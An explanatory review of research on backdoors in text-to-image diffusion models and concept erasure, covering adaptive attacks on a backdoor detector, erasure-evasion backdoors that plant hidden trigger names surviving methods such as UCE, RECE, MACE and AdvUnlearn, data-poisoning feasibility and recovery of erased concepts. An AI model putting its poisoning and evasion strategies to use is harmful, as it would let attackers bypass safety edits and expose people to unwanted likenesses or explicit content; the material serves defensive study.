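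The method could in principle remove SemBD, because the expanded prompts would keep the meaning that triggers it. It may be less effective against IBA, which often fails when a word is added to the prompt. The researchers did not test it on either backdoor. They also left VillanDiffusion out of the repair experiments, although it was the backdoor their detector found most easily.

### Has anyone attacked the repair?

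Wang, Gu and colleagues tested Backdoor Sentinel's detector against two attackers who knew how it worked. One trained the backdoored model to keep its noise predictions similar from step to step, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{attack}}=L_{\text{backdoor}}+\alpha\sum_t\lVert\hat\epsilon_t-\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

A larger $\alpha$ made the backdoor harder to detect, but also made the pictures much worse, with or without the trigger. A user would probably notice that such a model was faulty.

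The other attacker tried to confine the backdoor to the late steps, which the detector doesn't check. The success rate was zero for both BadT2I triggers, because the late steps only add fine detail. When the attacker confined the backdoor to the early steps, it always worked, and the detector was 93–94% accurate.

Detection also became much worse when the clean measurements came from a different guidance setting, because changing the setting shifts the predicted noise. Exploiting this weakness requires no skill, but the defender can fix it by keeping separate measurements for each setting.

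All of these tests target the detector, and none involves a backdoor designed to survive the fine-tuning that follows. Other researchers have built backdoors designed to survive concept erasure. An attacker who controls the weights could run the published repair on a copy of the model, see what survives and strengthen it. Each repair takes three minutes, so the attacker could repeat this many times before releasing the model.

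## Does concept erasure work on a model that was poisoned first?

Removing a backdoor normally requires the trigger, or at least a prompt that contains it. Concept erasure usually starts from the name of something the model shouldn't draw, such as "Morgan Freeman". But an attacker can plant a second name for the same person, such as a random string of letters. A defender who doesn't know about the string will erase the real name, test it and find that the model no longer draws him, but anyone who types the string may still get his face.

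Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, call this an erasure-evasion backdoor. The attacker plants it before the erasure by publishing either a poisoned model or images that end up in somebody's training data. The defender is an honest third party who erases harmful concepts from the model and then relies on the result.

### Why an edit to one name can miss another

UCE, which solves for new cross-attention weights in one step, shows the problem most clearly. Suppose the defender erases one concept with vector $c$, replaces it with a harmless one with vector $c^*$, and adds a small penalty $\lambda$ on changes to the matrix. With nothing on the preservation list, the output for any other word $t$ then changes by

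$$W_{\text{new}}t-W_{\text{old}}t=\frac{c\cdot t}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\,W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c).$$

The change in a word's output depends on how much its vector overlaps with the erased name's. If all the vectors have length 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, the name's output moves 91% of the distance to the replacement. The output for a trigger whose dot product with the name is 0.1 moves by 9% of that distance. The output for a trigger at right angles to the name doesn't move at all, so if a poisoned matrix gives that trigger the output for Morgan Freeman, it will still do so after the edit.

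The edit can also leave a way to produce the erased concept in a model that nobody poisoned. The earlier example used the vectors (1, 0) for "Van Gogh" and (0, 1) for "painting". With those vectors and the original matrix, this edit makes "Van Gogh" give (0.09, 0.91). But the vector (11, −10) now gives exactly (1, 0), the old output for "Van Gogh". No ordinary word has that vector, but someone who can feed vectors directly into the model could use it to get the old output.

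### How newer methods look for leftover routes

RECE, from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, searches for such vectors. After a UCE edit, it finds the vector $c'$ that comes closest to restoring the old output:

$$\min_{c'}\ \sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

The sum covers the key and value matrices in all the cross-attention layers, and $\lambda$ here is a separate penalty on the length of $c'$. RECE erases $c'$ the same way it erased the original name, then repeats the search. Without the length penalty, erasing $c'$ badly damaged pictures of unrelated things.

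The whole process takes about three seconds. A detector found 646 exposed body parts in the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures. UCE reduced that number to 186 and RECE to 66.

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses another way a concept can survive erasure. The text encoder mixes information between words, so the other words in a prompt about a puppy also carry traces of "puppy". When Lu, Wang and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one for the end-of-text marker, the model still generated a puppy.

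MACE therefore begins by editing the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, it makes them give the outputs they would give if the prompt said "sky" instead. It then trains a LoRA correction for each concept, which reduces the attention that the concept's own words receive where the object appears:

$$L=\sum\lVert A\odot M\rVert_F^2$$

Here $A$ is a word's attention map, and $M$ is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The sum runs over the words in the concept's name and over the attention layers. Finally, MACE merges the corrections into one set of weights. Lu and colleagues used MACE to erase up to 100 concepts. They trained the corrections mainly at fairly low noise levels, after the model has settled the general outline of a face. This should reduce the damage that erasing the actor Paul Walker does to pictures of other people called Paul.

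*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) adds a small eraser network after each cross-attention layer and trains it with ESD's steering objective. Between rounds, it learns vectors that bring the concept back when added to the concept's name, then trains the eraser to resist them. This is meant to block paraphrases as well as the name, so that a model with "car" erased won't draw a jeep. A penalty discourages changes to parts of the picture that the concept doesn't affect.

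AdvUnlearn also alternates between erasing a concept and searching for prompts that restore it, according to Braun and colleagues. But it changes the text encoder instead of adding erasers to the denoising network, and its loss includes a term that protects ordinary output.

These searches might find a planted trigger by chance, but each is limited. RECE searches only for inputs to the key and value matrices, and Receler's search always keeps the concept's own name in the prompt. MACE doesn't search for other names.

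### What survived in the celebrity tests

Braun and colleagues tested ESD, UCE, MACE, RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against four attackers. One could only supply training data. The other three could change the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or, in the deepest attack, weights throughout the denoising network.

In the main celebrity test, the trigger was a meaningless eight-letter string that stood for one of ten celebrities. Before any erasure, it produced the right face 74–92% of the time, depending on the attack. The attacks on the weights hardly affected the quality of ordinary pictures or the model's ability to draw other celebrities, but the data-only attack reduced the share of other celebrities that a face detector recognised from 92% to 77%.

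The table shows how often the trigger still produced the celebrity after the defender erased the name. The last column shows how often the detector recognised other celebrities after the same erasure on an unpoisoned model.

| Erasure method | Data only | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Deepest attack | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 38% | Under 10% | 69% | 82% | 91% |
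| ESD | 21% | Under 10% | 16% | 55% | 84% |
| MACE | 44% | Under 10% | Under 5% | 49% | 91% |
| RECE | 80% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 80% | 71% |
| Receler | 36% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 19% | 67% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.3% | 44% | 8% | 57% | 92% |

No method stopped all four attacks. AdvUnlearn almost completely removed the data-only backdoor and did little harm to the model's images of other celebrities, but the deepest attack still worked against it more than half the time. Receler resisted the deepest attack best, though the trigger still worked 19% of the time and the model became much worse at drawing other people.

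RECE damaged images of other celebrities nearly as much and gave much less protection. It did remove the cross-attention backdoor that UCE missed, probably because that backdoor lies in the matrices RECE searches. But the data-only backdoor survived RECE about twice as often as it survived plain UCE, and it isn't clear why.

Testing the erased name would have revealed little of this. When RECE was applied after the deepest attack, the name produced the celebrity only 9% of the time, but the trigger still did so 80% of the time. A defender who stopped erasing as soon as the name no longer worked would do even worse. In a test of Receler on three celebrities, the name had stopped working by about the 30th training round, when the trigger still worked roughly half the time. Further rounds weakened the trigger but also did more damage to pictures of other celebrities.

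AdvUnlearn and Receler might do better at other settings. Braun and colleagues used a faster, approximate version of AdvUnlearn's search, which still took seven hours, compared with about 30 seconds for UCE. They also ran Receler for 100 rounds instead of the usual 1,000 to limit the damage to other celebrities.

More thorough erasure would be hard to justify if the defender had several people to remove, because it can also damage the model's images of other people. When the researchers erased five celebrities from an unpoisoned model, the detector recognised other celebrities only 20% of the time after RECE, 16% after Receler and 34% after AdvUnlearn. The figure was about 90% after UCE or MACE.

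An attacker can also plant several triggers for one person. With three triggers for the same celebrity, each still worked 39–54% of the time after Receler, compared with 19% for a single trigger. But with some erasure methods, the extra triggers made the attack easier to notice. After RECE, the celebrity's real name worked 44% of the time, so testing that name would have shown that the erasure had failed.

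### Objects and explicit pictures

Braun and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten kinds of object, such as birds and ships, and with explicit content. For objects, the table shows the percentage of triggered pictures that a classifier assigned to the erased object. A model with no backdoor scores 10% because the classifier has to assign every picture to one of the ten kinds. For explicit content, the table shows the number of exposed body parts detected across 931 prompts.

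| Erasure method | Objects, data only | Objects, deepest attack | Body parts, not poisoned | Body parts, data only | Body parts, deepest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 84% | 94% | 83 | 262 | 897 |
| ESD | 48% | 71% | 197 | 126 | 820 |
| MACE | 65% | 74% | 45 | 54 | 315 |
| RECE | 93% | 94% | 52 | 333 | 819 |
| Receler | 39% | 35% | 34 | 156 | 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 28% | 62% | 18 | 2 | 38 |

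Receler and AdvUnlearn again held up best, but which of them did better depended on the attack. AdvUnlearn was weak against the text-encoder backdoor, which produced the erased object 83% of the time. Braun and colleagues suggest that a backdoor survives more easily when the attacker and the defender change the same part of the model. UCE fits this pattern: it edits only cross-attention, and the cross-attention attack succeeded against it 92% of the time on objects. RECE is an exception because it edits the same layers but stopped that attack.

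The increases in explicit content are harder to interpret. The largest, after erasure with RECE, was from 52 exposed body parts to 819, nearly 16 times as many. But the researchers put the trigger in front of 931 prompts that already asked for sexual content, so the trigger could have added nudity as well as undoing the erasure. This seems likely, because Gong and colleagues found only 646 exposed body parts in the unedited model's output for the full collection of 4,703 prompts, which includes those 931. The percentages also exaggerate small changes. AdvUnlearn's 111% increase under the deepest attack was only from 18 body parts to 38.

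### Could someone do this with training data alone?

The data-only results are the most worrying because the attacker never touches the model, but the attack used a lot of poisoned data. Braun and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 100,000 steps, one image–caption pair per step, with 1% of the data poisoned, so the model trained on about 1,000 poisoned pairs. One percent of LAION-Aesthetic would be six million pairs.

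A real attacker might not need such a large share, because a random string, unlike the word "dog", has no clean pictures to outweigh. Braun and colleagues write that a lower share of poison should work if the model trains for longer, though they didn't test this. Because they fine-tuned an existing model, the experiment doesn't show how many pairs an attacker would need to poison a model trained from scratch.

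Filtering the data should work better here than against Nightshade, because the poison consists of unaltered pictures with a strange word in the caption. Recaptioning would probably remove the word, and TraceGuard might catch it. The attacker could make the trigger less conspicuous by using a made-up personal name, which worked about as well as the random string in tests before erasure.

### Newer models

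The researchers could get only three of the six erasure methods, UCE, ESD and RECE, to run properly on Stable Diffusion 2.1, despite trying many settings. The deepest attack on celebrities survived 87% of the time after UCE, 71% after ESD and 91% after RECE. The data-only attack survived 75% of the time after RECE, but no more than 16% after UCE or ESD.

The text-encoder attack hardly ever survived erasure on this model, but after ESD, prompts with the celebrity's real name still produced the celebrity's likeness 56% of the time, compared with 13% on an unpoisoned model. If an established erasure method works unexpectedly badly, that may be a sign that somebody has poisoned the model.

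The preliminary test on FLUX covered only explicit content and two erasure methods, ESD and UCE, and didn't include the data-only attack. After the deepest attack, the number of exposed body parts rose from 275 to 761 with ESD and from 245 to 702 with UCE. Both methods also worked less well on unpoisoned FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These results suggest the weakness isn't limited to older designs, but they don't show whether the more robust methods would help on FLUX.

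### Can a defender find the second name?

A detector may flag the trigger as an unusual input even if erasure doesn't remove it. Braun and colleagues ran T2IShield, which detects unusual attention maps, on the deepest celebrity backdoor. It separated triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of about 90%.

This result is encouraging because the deepest attack was the hardest to erase. But it does not show how many triggers T2IShield would catch at a low false positive rate, and the attack, unlike IBA, wasn't designed to hide from the detector. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose a trigger to avoid detection.

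If the defender has a clean copy of the model, they can also compare its weights with the suspect model's. Braun and colleagues did this with WeightWatcher, which checks the statistics of a network's weight matrices. The cross-attention attack stood out, but the text-encoder attack and the deepest attack were harder to see.

Erasure and detection could work well together. A defender who catches one triggered prompt and identifies the trigger string can erase that string as well as the concept's name. Nobody has tested this combination on these backdoors, and the defender would have to repeat it for every trigger the attacker planted.

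### Erased concepts also return in unpoisoned models

Researchers had recovered erased concepts well before anyone tried planting a second name for one. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven erasure methods on unpoisoned models. All seven worked when the prompt named the concept. They then used Concept Inversion, which learns a new word vector that restores the concept without changing the model's weights.

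With the learned vector, a classifier recognised the erased object in 58% of pictures on average, up from 10% without it. For people's identities, the share rose from 8% to 67%. Human judges' average rating of how closely the pictures resembled an erased artistic style rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, searched for starting noise (latents), rather than prompts, that would reproduce an erased concept. They worked backwards from pictures of the concept and found many such latents for each picture. These latents were about as likely as those for pictures of other things, so a defender couldn't simply block unusual ones. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that erasing a concept completely may be intractable.

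Both methods give the model extra information about the concept, through a learned vector or a carefully chosen latent, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovered picture comes from the edited model and how much from that information. They also require more access and effort than using a backdoor. A person using an online image service usually can't submit a custom vector or latent, but they can type a trigger that somebody has posted on a forum.

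### Looking for the concept inside the edited model

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* examines the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on during image generation. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split these activations into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers trained the autoencoders on the original model, then used them to compare the model before and after erasure.

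They gave both models pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog. For each feature $i$, they measured the average difference between the two prompts in the original model, $\mu_{N,i}$, and in the edited one, $\mu_{E,i}$. The share of the difference that survives erasure is

$$R_i=\frac{\mu_{E,i}}{\mu_{N,i}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With $A_i$ for how consistently the feature distinguishes the concept in the original model, each feature gets the score

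$$V_i=A_i(1-R_i).$$

Suppose two features both have $A=4$ and a difference of 2.0. If erasure reduces the first feature's difference to 0.2, then $R=0.1$ and its score is 3.6. If erasure reduces the second feature's difference only to 1.8, its score is 0.4. The audit selects the features with the highest scores, which are the ones that erasure suppressed most.

The researchers then added the original values of about 30 such features back into the edited model while it generated pictures. They counted the concept as recovered if it returned at least 20 percentage points more often than it did with randomly chosen features.

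The study covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods, including UCE, MACE and two versions of ESD. It did not test RECE, Receler or AdvUnlearn. Of the 78 possible pairs of concept and method, 67 had enough suitable test pictures. The researchers tried two rules for choosing which layers to change. One recovered the concept in 22 pairs and the other in 37. At least one rule worked in 40 pairs, but that total depends on picking the better rule for each pair after seeing the results.

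Recovery was much more common for objects and nudity (26 of 28 pairs) than for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos (14 of 39). Failing to recover a concept doesn't show that it has gone, because other directions sometimes worked better. For instance, the average difference between the activations for the two prompts restored more of the artistic styles than the selected features did.

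### Recovery or reconstruction?

The researchers call the main results exploratory, partly because they made some decisions after seeing test results and reused the same test scenes. In the main experiment, the method restored cats in 76% of the test pictures after UCE. In a later test with new scenes, it restored them in only 7 of 48 pictures, while random features restored them in none. The later test included harder prompts, and even the original model passed in only 21 of the 48 cases, so the edited model recovered about a third of the original's performance.

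Automatic detectors can also count fragments as successes. Some pictures were covered in cat fur but contained no cat, and in some where the bicycle was recovered, repeated bicycle frames filled the picture and displaced the person in the prompt. Three people judged a small sample of the cat pictures and found that 10 of 20 showed both a recognisable cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

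The bigger problem is that the added values come from the original model, so they may supply the concept instead of uncovering it. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers added the cat features while asking an edited model for dogs. A detector found a cat in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 of 40 when they added random features. An edited model that draws a cat when given cat features hasn't necessarily kept its own knowledge of cats. The researchers acknowledge that their audit doesn't measure how much information remains.

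Even so, the result matters for poisoned models. If the later layers can still turn the right activations into a recognisable person, a backdoor that survives erasure could produce those activations and generate the person without the erased name.

A defender couldn't use the audit to find out whether such a backdoor exists. The audit needs a clean original for comparison, and the researchers tested no poisoned models. Braun and colleagues propose that developers of erasure methods check more directly, by planting a known backdoor, erasing the concept and seeing whether the trigger still works.
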